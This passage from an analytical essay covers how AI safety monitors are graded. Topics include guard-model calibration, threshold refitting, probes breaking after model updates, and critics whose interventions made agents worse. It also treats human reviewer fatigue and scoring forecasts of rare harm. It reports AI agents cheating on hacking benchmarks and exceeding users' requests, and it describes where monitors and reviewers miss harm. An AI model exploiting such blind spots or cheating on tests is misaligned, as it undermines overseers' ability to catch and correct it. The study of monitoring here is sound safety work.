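None of Gao's thresholds relied on reading the scores as probabilities. An operator with accurate probabilities could calculate a threshold from its costs instead of fitting one. But monitors' probabilities are often far from accurate, and the size of the error varies with the kind of traffic.

Researchers usually measure calibration with the *expected calibration error*. They group cases by the monitor's stated confidence and average the gap between that confidence and how often the monitor is right. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a prompt or reply is safe. Across 12 public datasets, most were overconfident. Even the best had an average error of 14 percentage points on prompts and 11 on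 replies. For one model, Llama-Guard, the error ranged from 9 points on one set of prompts to 68 on another.

Disguised attacks made a large difference. WildGuard had a calibration error of 6 points on the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, but 35 points on prompts written with jailbreak techniques. Its F1 score on the jailbreak prompts was still 92.8%. (F1 is a kind of average of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are real.)

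A monitor with that F1 score is wrong on at most about 13% of cases, so overconfidence alone can't explain a 35-point gap. If both published figures are right, WildGuard must have been underconfident in many of its correct verdicts on jailbreaks, although it was overconfident on ordinary prompts. A correction fitted on the ordinary prompts would make its jailbreak scores worse.

The usual correction divides the logarithm of every score's odds by a single number, the *temperature*, fitted on labelled cases. A temperature above 1 moves all scores towards 50% without changing their order. Hu, in *Safety-Flag*, fitted a separate temperature for each of six general-purpose language models used for content moderation. The models' average confidence was 94%, but their average accuracy was 74%. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and reduced the calibration error to between about a third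 and a sixth of its original value.

Hu reports that the correction changed no decisions, but this holds only at a threshold of 50%. With the temperature of 5.9 fitted for Qwen2.5-32B, a score of 99.9% becomes 76% and a score of 1% becomes 31%. An operator who acts at a 10% risk would ignore the case scored at 1% before the correction and flag it afterwards.

Hu's test set was also balanced, so scores on real traffic would need the base-rate correction. If 1% of cases are harmful, the 76% becomes about 3%, which is too low for almost any action except a quick review, even though the original score looked nearly certain. Hu fitted the temperatures on half the items and tested them on the other half, so the study doesn't show whether they would work on a new kind of content.

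The best model in Hu's study also depends on the base rate. When 1% of content is harmful and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, OLMo-2-7B, which flags very little, performs best of the six. But Hu's error rates imply that in every 1,000 items, it would raise about 97 false alarms and miss about five of the ten harmful items. Together, those errors are as bad as 151 false alarms, while flagging nothing, an option Hu's comparison doesn't include, would be as bad as 100. These results are for each model's default cut-off, and a higher one might make OLMo worth using.

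### Refitting a threshold on ten labels

*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides some good evidence for fitting the threshold later. Jev is a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities, and its developer, TypeSafe AI, trained it specifically to be calibrated. The researchers used it to look for ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, reward hacking and obeying planted instructions, in 7,193 outputs from five small open models across 44 benchmarks.

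Jev ranked cases well without any training on these benchmarks. Using one generic question, changed only to name the misbehaviour, it had a median AUROC of 0.886 across the 31 benchmarks where that question could be used. On 25 of them, it beat both a word-and-phrase classifier trained on the benchmark's own labels and a simple rule based on reply length.

Its probabilities were much less reliable. The median calibration error within a benchmark was 0.168, or about 17 percentage points. Because the samples were small, even perfectly calibrated scores would have had an error of about 0.074. When Guo and colleagues pooled all the benchmarks, the error fell to 0.047, because scores too high on some benchmarks offset scores too low on others. Suppose a monitor gives every case in two equally large groups a probability of 20%, and the true rates are 10% and 30%. It looks perfectly calibrated overall,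 but an operator whose traffic resembles only one of the groups gets probabilities that are off by 10 percentage points.

The main cause was that Jev's average score differed from the true share of misbehaviour by a median of 12.5 percentage points. To correct this, the researchers tried a version of the base-rate correction that estimates the new base rate from the scores alone, but it made Jev's decisions worse. The median F1 score, 0.706 with a cut-off of 50%, fell to between 0.571 and 0.690. The method assumes that harmful cases get the same range of scores everywhere and only their number changes, which apparently wasn't true here.

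Fitting a new cut-off for each benchmark worked better. With ten labelled items, the median F1 score rose from 0.706 to 0.793. Using many more labels raised it to 0.822, so ten labels achieved about three quarters of that gain.

That gain came mostly from benchmarks whose labels nobody had checked against human judgments or known answers. On the benchmarks with validated labels, fitting the cut-off on ten items lowered F1 by 0.025 compared with leaving it at 50%. Labels can be very unreliable. On one benchmark, two language-model judges following the same official instructions had an agreement score of 0.05, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

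Choosing a cut-off by F1 also implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. For calibrated scores, the cut-off that gives the highest F1 is always half that F1 score. The researchers put this cut-off at about 42% here, which treats a miss as about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm. The results therefore don't show how well ten labels would work for an operator who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad.

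Ten labels from real traffic would also provide little information about rare harm. If 1% of runs are harmful, ten random runs have a 90% chance of including no harmful ones, and an operator would have to label about 1,000 runs to find ten that are harmful. Fitting the threshold later therefore works best when misbehaviour is common.

### When the model or the traffic changes

A new threshold can't help if the monitor's scores no longer rank risky cases above safe ones. This could happen when a developer updates a model but keeps the old probe, because the same activation may now represent something different.

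Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such a change in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text, then added random noise to the embeddings without retraining the classifiers. AUROC fell from 0.85–0.90 to about 0.50, which is no better than chance. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had confidence above 0.80. An operator who watched only average confidence could easily have missed the failure.

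The paper describes the noise as a shift of about 2%, but it was probably much larger. By the paper's formula, noise of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions has a total length of about 0.6, while the embedding has a length of 1. The paper also warns that real updates may behave differently. The experiment is good evidence that high confidence doesn't show a monitor is still working, but we can learn little from it about how often model updates break probes.

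Traffic can change without any update to the model. *What Can Be Enforced?* examines guarantees that a threshold will limit missed violations. These guarantees hold only if violations in deployment resemble those in the calibration data, and an attacker can break that condition by rewording a request. The monitor's decisions can also change the traffic. If it blocks an agent's command, the agent may try one it wouldn't otherwise have used. Error rates measured without blocking may therefore be wrong when the monitor blocks commands.

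### Misses that nobody sees

Operators can often tell when false alarms increase, because reviewers check the alarms and users complain about blocked work. Misses are much harder to notice, since nobody normally checks a run that raised no alarm. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty in its own monitoring.

Government testers also have difficulty measuring how much cheating their tools miss. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in its tests of AI systems. It estimated the monitor's misses from examples that people had found by hand, and it describes its cheating rates as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, checked every successful cheat it reported but warns that its tool may have missed others.

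A more thorough search can find far more cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and that another audit found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. It also reports an audit of 1,518 attempts, each checked individually. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of successful attempts involved cheating. The audits covered different models and tasks, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from cheats that the earlier searches missed.

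The most direct way to estimate misses is to review a random sample of unflagged runs, but this is expensive. Suppose reviewers have found 90 harmful runs among those the broad monitor flagged. They then spend $20,000 checking 1,000 of its 8,920 unflagged runs and find no harmful ones. At 95% confidence, up to 0.3% of the unflagged runs, or about 27, could still be harmful, so the monitor's detection rate could be from 77% to 100%. Planting known attacks in the traffic is cheaper, but it only measures detection of the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

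Net benefit is practical to compare in deployment because its formula includes true and false alarms but not misses. A company can run two monitors side by side, review every alarm from both and work out which has the higher net benefit at its threshold, without knowing how much harm both missed. Calculating AUROC or the Brier score also requires outcomes for the runs that neither monitor flagged. The company still needs to estimate the misses for a deployment decision.

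### What would settle the dispute

The existing evidence favours fitting the threshold later when misbehaviour is common and labels are reliable. When harm is rare, the operator may have too few harmful cases to fit a threshold, and a probability corrected for the base rate may be the best available guide, even if rough.

A trial on real traffic could test this. A company would set one threshold from its costs and the monitor's output probabilities, updating only the base rate, and refit a second every month on a fixed number of new labels, perhaps 100 in one version and 1,000 in another. Both would use the same monitor, so any difference would come from the threshold. The trial would need to run for several months and include at least one update to the monitored model. It would also need random checks of runs without alarms, to measure the base rate and see whether the monitor still ranked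 runs as well as before.

The trial would compare each threshold's net benefit, calculated at the company's own threshold probability, with the best that any cut-off could have achieved. If the threshold based on probabilities stayed close to that best value, the monitor's probabilities would be good enough to act on. If it did worse while the refitted one stayed close, ranking and a supply of labels would matter more, and the trial would show how many labels an operator needs. If the best achievable value fell sharply after the update, the monitor would need retraining, because changing the threshold could not restore the lost net benefit.

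Gao's tests on AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench come closest to such a trial, since they fixed the thresholds in advance. But they used a small open model on artificial tasks, had too few cases and didn't measure what reviews or blocked actions cost.

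## Whether acting on an alarm does good

Even if a monitor's scores and threshold remain reliable in deployment, its alarms prevent harm only when the response to them works. A reviewer may approve the dangerous command anyway, or an interruption may disrupt an agent that was doing well. As usually calculated, AUROC, the Brier score and net benefit don't account for what happens after an alarm, because they only compare the monitor's output with whether each case was harmful.

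### An accurate critic that made agents worse

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an accurate monitor interrupts an agent. The monitor, called a critic, is a small language model that reads an agent's steps and estimates the probability that the task will fail. The researchers trained it on 7,636 steps from agents answering questions, labelled by whether the agent eventually succeeded. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.94.

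The researchers tried two responses when the estimated probability of failure passed 60%. *Rollback* undid the agent's latest action and let the agent try again. *Append* let the action stand but added a message with a prediction of failure and a request to reconsider. The critic could intervene up to three times per task. The researchers tested each response with raw and temperature-corrected probabilities, for a total of four versions.

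They used three benchmarks: 100 multi-step reasoning questions from HotPotQA, 30 tasks from GAIA that require research and tools, and 202 household tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation. The table shows each agent's success rate without the critic, then the range across the four versions with the critic.

| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% → 50–55% | 19% → 9–15% | 5.8% → 6.9–8.6% |
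| GLM-4.7 | 70% → 67–70% | 34% → 23–31% | 14.7% → 13.4–15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64% → 35–39% | 47% → 12–17% | 16.1% → 15.3–16.6% |

On HotPotQA, rollback with raw probabilities cut MiniMax's success rate from 64% to 38% but left GLM's at 70%. The damage came from interrupting agents that had the right answer in their first two steps. In one case, Qwen correctly answered 1974, then searched at length after three interventions and settled on 2004. MiniMax often ran out of steps, and the share of questions it never answered rose from 3% to 46%.

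At all six thresholds the researchers tried, Qwen did worse with the critic than without it. At the 60% threshold, it answered 51% of the questions correctly, compared with 49% when it was interrupted equally often but at random.

Part of this is an ordinary false-alarm problem. In one round of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen got 58 right on its own. With rollback, the critic intervened three times on 78 of the 100, so it must have interrupted at least 36 questions that Qwen had got right without it. A high AUROC doesn't rule that out, because AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms a given threshold will cause over a whole task. The AUROC of 0.94 also comes from only 21 test tasks.

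### When intervening pays

Vasudev and colleagues give a rule for when to intervene. Let *p* be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it spoils. Intervention then rescues *pr* of all tasks and spoils (1 − *p*)*d*, so the success rate changes by

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*.

This is positive when *pr* > (1 − *p*)*d*. Adding *pd* to both sides gives *p*(*r* + *d*) > *d*, and so

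*p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

The rule has the same form as the threshold probability, *C*/(*B* + *C*), with the share rescued replacing the saving *B* and the share spoiled replacing the cost *C*. A developer can measure both shares by running tasks, whereas the saving and the cost have to be judged.

In the round of 100 questions, rollback turned 7 of Qwen's 42 failures into successes (17%) and 11 of its 58 successes into failures (19%). At these rates, rollback would have helped overall only if Qwen had failed more than about 53% of the questions. It failed 42%, so rollback left it with four fewer successes.

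The researchers recommend estimating these shares in a small pilot before turning on a critic. Their pilot with Qwen used 50 ALFWorld tasks. Intervention rescued about 12% of failures and spoiled about 56% of successes, which put the threshold at 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. Qwen failed on 89% of the tasks, above the threshold, so the rule predicted a gain of roughly 4.5 percentage points. On all 202 tasks, the best version raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%, a gain of 2.8 points. The researchers treat this as evidence of the direction of the effect, not its exact size.

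The rule is arithmetic, so it must hold for the tasks used to calculate it, but there is little evidence that a pilot predicts the results on other tasks. Qwen succeeded on only about five of the 50 pilot tasks in each round, so the 56% is a very rough estimate. The paper's pooled counts for HotPotQA and GAIA also conflict with its main results. They show far more rescued tasks than spoiled ones for GLM (58 against 13) and Qwen (66 against 31), though neither agent improved on either benchmark.

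These experiments measured failed tasks, not harm. Rollback and append both rely on the same agent to find a better approach, which it may be unable to do. Permanently halting a run, however, will usually prevent any damage the agent hasn't yet done. The results are therefore a stronger warning against rollback and append than against halting.

### Reviewers who tire

When a person responds to the alarms, the number of alarms may affect how well they do it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to include many hard cases. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and set these costs:

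| Label | Let through | Sent to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

Fixed rules scored the risk of the clear cases, and a language model scored the rest. With these costs and a perfect reviewer, escalating almost every case was the cheapest policy.

Turan then replaced the perfect reviewer with one who tires. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. The next table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through because the monitor never escalated them or the reviewer missed them.

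| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse than escalating at a middle rate at all three capacities. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people, and acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. The simulated reviewer also never recovers from fatigue, and two thirds of the actions count as dangerous, far more than in normal use. The last two columns give all dangerous actions equal weight, although in the cost table some misses are ten times as bad as others.

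Turan also reports that three reviewer personas, all played by a language model, agreed only moderately about which actions are risky (0.52, where 1 is perfect). The score therefore doesn't show how much human reviewers disagree.

Experiments confirm that people miss many unsafe actions, though the reasons are less clear. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's proposed actions, half of them unsafe. The volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe actions when given an ordinary prompt, but 24% when the screen showed the user's original instructions and explained what the action would do in combination with earlier steps. With the more detailed screen, they typically took 33 seconds to decide instead of 16, and they approved slightly fewer of the safe actions. So a company may be able to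 prevent much more harm by improving the approval screen, without changing its monitor.

Fewer prompts don't always make people more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared ways of supervising an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who were asked about every action let through about 40% of those seven. Others, who first wrote standing rules, got an average of 11 prompts instead of 18 but let through about 60%, mostly by approving the actions when asked. The two designs differed in other ways, so this doesn't disprove that frequent prompts cause fatigue, but it is a reason not to assume that cutting alarms will improve reviews.

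Reviewers may also get used to approving over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, and the study didn't measure its quality directly.

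Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability of human confirmation.

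### Adding the response to net benefit

The standard formula for net benefit gives full credit for every true alarm. A simple extension multiplies the true alarms by *e*, the chance that the response prevents the harm:

adjusted net benefit = *e* × (true alarms / *n*) − (false alarms / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

Here *t* is the threshold probability that would apply if the response always worked. If the value assigned to a true alarm already allows for failed responses, including *e* would count those failures twice.

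Suppose reviewers catch 95% of the flagged harmful runs when they have 60 alarms to read, but only 50% when they have 1,080. The narrow monitor raises 60 alarms, 50 of them true, so its reviewers prevent 47.5 harms on average. The broad monitor raises 1,080 alarms, 90 of them true, and its reviewers prevent 45. At a 1% threshold, the broad monitor's net benefit falls from 0.0080 to 0.0035, below the narrow monitor's, which falls from 0.0050 to 0.0047. The broad monitor's reviewers would have to catch at least 64% of the harmful runs it flags for it to have the higher net benefit again.

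The value of *e* should also allow for harm that would not have happened anyway, so it should be the chance of avoiding the harm with the response minus the chance of avoiding it without the response. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that agents corrected 725 of 1,403 errors themselves, often within a few steps. An alarm about one of those errors would have been correct but unnecessary. Agents can't undo every kind of harm, though, and text typed in the wrong box is easier to fix than an email already sent.

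In *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, Taseen and Ethier (2021) assessed four models that would alert doctors to discuss care preferences with hospital patients likely to die within a year. In 69% of the relevant hospital stays, doctors had already recorded the patient's wishes about resuscitation. If each model raised alerts for 10% of admissions and doctors acted on every alert, it would take 5.4 to 10.9 alerts to help one more patient. All four models had AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.86, but only two had a higher net benefit than usual care.

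In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers calculate the net benefit that remains when a hospital lacks the resources to act on every alert, for example because it has too few intensive care beds.

### Whether the monitor is to blame

Defenders of the usual measures can reply that these problems lie in the response to alarms, not in the grading of monitors, because a poor response doesn't make a monitor less accurate. If tired reviewers approve dangerous commands, the company should hire more reviewers or give them better screens. If an agent can't cope with a warning, the company should halt the run instead.

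The algebra supports this reply when the response works equally well for every monitor. Dividing the adjusted formula by *e* doesn't change which monitor comes first, and it gives the ordinary formula, except that each false alarm counts 1/*e* times as much. A response that works half the time therefore raises a threshold of 1% to about 2%. At the original 1% threshold, the broad monitor would still beat the narrow one if the response worked more than about 25% of the time. It would lose with reviewers like the testers in Anthropic's paid experiment, who refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

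Better prediction can also make the same response more valuable. In *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, a model with an AUROC of 0.85 led to larger savings from preventing hospital readmissions than one with 0.73. The simulation held the intervention's effectiveness constant, so it shows the value of better ranking when the response is equally good for both models.

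Vasudev and colleagues estimate that, with perfect prediction, interrupting only the HotPotQA runs that would otherwise fail would have raised their agents' success rate by 4 to 8 percentage points. The real critic produced no gain, so better detection would have helped, though modestly.

The reply is weaker when the monitor affects how well the response works. The broad monitor gives reviewers 18 times as many alarms as the narrow one. A company could share them among 18 people who each read 60, and if they all caught 95% of the harmful runs, the broad monitor would prevent about 85 harms. But only 1 in 12 of its alarms is real, compared with 5 in 6 for the narrow monitor. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't change that proportion, and reviewers who rarely see a real alarm may become careless however few alarms they read.

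Monitors also differ in when they raise an alarm and what information they give the reviewer. An alarm before a deletion is more useful than one after it. A text monitor can produce an explanation of what looks wrong, while a probe may produce only a number. A company choosing between two monitors should therefore grade each one together with the response it will trigger, though it's reasonable to grade detection separately while developing a monitor.

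### Running the same tasks with and without intervention

The direct way to measure a response is to run the same tasks with and without it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*. They sometimes gave an agent out-of-date information about its surroundings, then continued two copies of each run from the same point, giving only one a fresh observation first. Among 106 ALFWorld tasks, the fresh observation rescued 17 runs and spoiled 10 when the agent's information was out of date. When the information was correct, it rescued 2 and spoiled 6.

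Xiao and colleagues used such pairs to train a policy that predicts whether intervening will help, and tested it on 75 other tasks under four conditions. The policy raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%. Two simpler policies, which only detected that something was wrong, raised it by 1.7 and 2.0 percentage points. The differences between the policies were within the margin of error, so the experiment doesn't establish that predicting whether intervening will help works better than detecting that something is wrong.

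A comparison group can also make a result look much smaller. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that sends corrective instructions to coding agents. A language model judged that the agent recovered in 91% of runs with a single correction. But when Meta turned the system on for half its traffic for 15 days, failed tool calls fell only from 5.29% to 5.07%, and engineers had to step in 4.2% less often. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the live test included many runs that needed no correction. Still, some of the agents that recovered would probably have done so without the correction. The live test is good evidence that intervening can help.

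A trial for harm monitors would run each task in a sandbox without intervention, with the broad monitor and with the narrow one. It would record the harm done, the useful work lost and the cost of the reviews. It would need several runs of each kind because agents' results vary. By Vasudev and colleagues' figures, taking the better of two HotPotQA attempts would raise Qwen's success from 57% to 68%. If those were ordinary attempts, a second try alone would correct the answer on about 11 tasks in 100, and a trial with single runs could wrongly credit those corrections to the monitor's intervention.

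The trial should also vary how many alarms each reviewer reads and keep harmful cases as rare as they are in real use. If the monitor with the higher ordinary net benefit also did best at every workload once the response to alarms was counted, a company could grade the monitor and improve the response separately. If the best monitor depended on the workload, the company would have to measure *e* for each monitor before choosing one.

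## Whether forecasts of rare harm can be graded

A company can run the same task in a sandbox with and without a monitor, but it can release a system to the world only once. Suppose holding back a new model would cost $20 million, and a major cyberattack by criminals using the model would do $1 billion of damage. If the company counts that damage in full, it should hold the model back when the probability of such an attack is at least 2%. One forecaster puts the probability at 1%, so the expected loss is $10 million and the company should release the model. Another puts it at 3%, so the expected loss is $30 million and the company should wait. The company has to decide which forecaster to believe.

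### Why a ranking is little help

AUROC can't show whether a forecast of rare harm is accurate, because it measures only how well the forecaster ranks events, and the company needs the probability of a single event. A forecaster who gives three planned releases risks of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% has the same AUROC as one who gives them 10%, 20% and 30%. If the company releases only models with a risk below 2%, it would release all three based on the first forecaster's numbers and none based on the second's.

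AUROC often can't be calculated for rare events, because it requires at least one event that happened to pair with those that didn't. If a forecaster answers thirty independent questions, each about an event with a 1% chance, there is a 74% chance that none of the events occurs. A ranking could still help a company decide which of several planned releases to examine first.

### Four hundred questions

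The Brier score does grade the probability itself, but telling these two forecasters apart takes a lot of outcomes. On a single question with outcome *y*, the gap between their squared errors is

(0.03 − *y*)² − (0.01 − *y*)² = 0.0008 − 0.04*y*.

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who always says 1% does better than one who always says 3% by 0.0008 on each question where nothing happens, and worse by 0.0392 on each question where an event occurs. The two tie when events occur on exactly 2% of the questions.

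Suppose the true chance is 1% on every question. The 1% forecaster's average lead is then 0.0008 − 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004. The standard deviation of the gap is 0.04 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.004, so after *n* questions the standard error of the average lead is 0.004/√*n*. The lead reaches two standard errors when

*n* = (2 × 0.004 / 0.0004)² = 400.

At thirty questions a year, that would take more than 13 years. If the true chance is 3%, outcomes vary more, so showing that the other forecaster is better takes about 1,160 questions.

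Changing the measure doesn't remove the problem. With the log score, the company would need about 580 questions if the true probability is 1% and 840 if it is 3%. Net benefit at a 2% threshold ranks the two forecasters the same way as the Brier score, because the 3% forecaster would act every time, the 1% forecaster never would, and acting every time is better only if events happen on more than 2% of the questions.

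With only thirty questions, a single event can decide which forecaster scores better. Even if the true chance of each event is 3%, there is a 40% chance that none happens and the forecaster who said 1% wins. In such a year, a forecaster who said 0 throughout would beat both.

The figure of 400 also assumes that the questions are independent. If they come in groups of ten about the same AI model, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the company needs about 1,120 questions. It needs far more for rarer events. Distinguishing a forecast of 1 in 10,000 from one of 3 in 10,000 takes about 40,000 questions if the lower forecast is right.

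Acting on a forecast can also prevent anyone from observing the outcome. If the company holds the model back because of the 3% forecast, nobody learns whether the attack would have happened.

### Adding commoner questions

An obvious remedy, grading forecasters on a larger mix of questions that are mostly about more common events, can obscure skill at forecasting rare ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens.

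Their example has 50 questions with a 50% base rate, such as who will win a close election, and 50 with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who knows only the base rates has an expected Brier score of 0.25 on the first group and 0.0475 on the second, for an average of about 0.149. Predicting every rare event perfectly would lower that average only to 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate for rare events but cuts the score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.1, and so looks much better than one who predicts the rare events perfectly.

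The imbalance grows as the events get rarer. With a base rate of 1%, perfect foresight on the rare events would lower the Brier score by 0.0099 per question. Only sorting the even-odds questions into those with a 60% chance and those with a 40% chance would lower it slightly more, by 0.0100.

The log score gives more credit for predicting rare events than the Brier score does. In the original example, suppose the second forecaster reached 0.15 by sorting the even-odds questions into 82% and 18% chances. Perfect foresight on the rare events would then improve the average log score by 0.10, and the second forecaster's skill would improve it by 0.11, so the two forecasters would score almost the same.

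AUROC has a different weakness on such a mixture. A forecaster who gives every question its group's base rate would have an AUROC of about 0.78 just by knowing that close elections are less predictable than rare disasters.

Calibration can mislead too. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecast that gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. That forecast is less well calibrated, since one in five front-runners won rather than one in ten, but it is much more informative. Its Brier score is 14% better than the uniform forecast's, and its log score is 43% better.

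Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend reporting at least the Brier score, calibration and the log score. If a forecasting system does better on all three, they would also report its advantage over other forecasters, for example as profits in a prediction market. This is sensible for comparing general forecasters, but a company worried about rare harm should also ask for the scores on the rare questions alone, even though there may be too few outcomes to conclude much.

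The research group Epoch AI describes how ForecastBench, a live test of AI forecasters, adjusts its Brier scores for question difficulty. This makes it fairer to compare forecasters who answered different questions. But if everyone answers the same questions, subtracting a fixed amount for each question's difficulty leaves the gaps between forecasters unchanged, so rare events still count for little.

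Mistakes in recording outcomes distort grades more when events are rare. In earlier work, Paleka's group found that an automated system for resolving questions got 1% to 5% of them wrong. If such a system gets 1% wrong at random, events with a true chance of 1% will appear to happen about 2% of the time. Forecasters who say 1% and 3% would then have almost the same expected score, however many questions they answered.

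### Questions from the past

Backtesting is a quicker way to get hundreds of outcomes. Researchers ask a language model to forecast events that have already happened, using only information from before them. The answers must not appear in the model's training data or search results, which is hard to guarantee. Search engines return pages updated after the supposed date of the forecast, and training data sometimes includes events after the official cutoff.

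Even the choice of question can reveal the answer. If researchers in 2025 grade the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?", the answer has to be no, because a yes could not be confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Many backtests also draw their questions from news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. This is a particular problem for rare harm, where nearly all the evidence consists of days on which nothing happened.

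*AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on published claims that models match the best human forecasters, because those claims rest on backtests. In live quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, professionals outscored bots in every contest, though in one quarter the lead was within the margin of error. But live contests have few questions. In the spring 2026 contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professionals answered 99 of the 297 questions, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. If all 99 had been about events with a 1% chance, we would expect about one to happen.

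Contests can also reward gambling. Suppose 100 questions all depend on one election with even odds. An honest forecaster answers 50% to each and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who picks a winner and answers every question as if that result were certain scores either 0 or 1. The gambler's expected score is 0.5, which is twice as bad, but the gambler beats the honest forecaster half the time. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that one lucky guess can't determine the whole result.

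### Live markets and trained forecasters

Prophet Arena avoids the leaks of backtesting by asking models about events before they happen. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, tested 23 models on 1,367 events from Kalshi, a prediction market, where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. The price of a contract works as the market's probability. Every model got the same news and the same prices. This table gives the results for five of the models and for the market prices themselves, for events settled before October 11, 2025:

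| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Returned per dollar bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | 94.3 cents |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 0.069 | 89.9 cents |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | 86.4 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | 90.9 cents |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | 88.3 cents |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 80.5 cents |

The Brier scores are all between 0.18 and 0.22. A forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25. GPT-5 has the best Brier score and the best return, but Claude Sonnet 4 is the best calibrated. Market prices have the second-best Brier score and the worst calibration. Grok-4 has a better Brier score than Claude Sonnet 4 but would have lost more money.

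Unlike the other measures, the betting return grades decisions. The researchers bet $1 on each contract, choosing "yes" if the model's probability was above the market price and "no" if it was below. If the price is 2 cents, a forecast of 3% leads to the same bet as a forecast of 90%. The return resembles net benefit with a different threshold for each question, set by the market price instead of by how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss.

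These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well forecast better. The results also provide little evidence about rare harm, since 76% of the events were in sports. Even with 1,367 events, the margins of error on the Brier scores of GPT-5 and Grok-4 overlap.

In August 2026, another study showed that forecasters with similar Brier scores can differ in other ways. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions from the news, rewarding each copy with a different strictly proper score. They then tested every copy on 965 new questions, and the answer was yes for 28.5% of them. The scores were the Brier score, the log score, the spherical score and two "beta" scores, Beta(2,8), which gives more weight to low probabilities, and Beta(8,8), which gives more weight to those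 near 50%.

| Score used in training | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

The Brier scores of the five trained models are within 0.008 of each other, but the largest calibration error is more than twice the smallest. In theory, all five training scores reward honesty equally, but training is limited, and each score corrects some errors more strongly than others.

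Some of the differences are probably due to chance. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier and log training three times each, the average AUROC was identical and the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score. The log-trained models were still better calibrated on average (a calibration error of 0.043 against 0.066), though one of the three was no better calibrated than the Brier-trained models.

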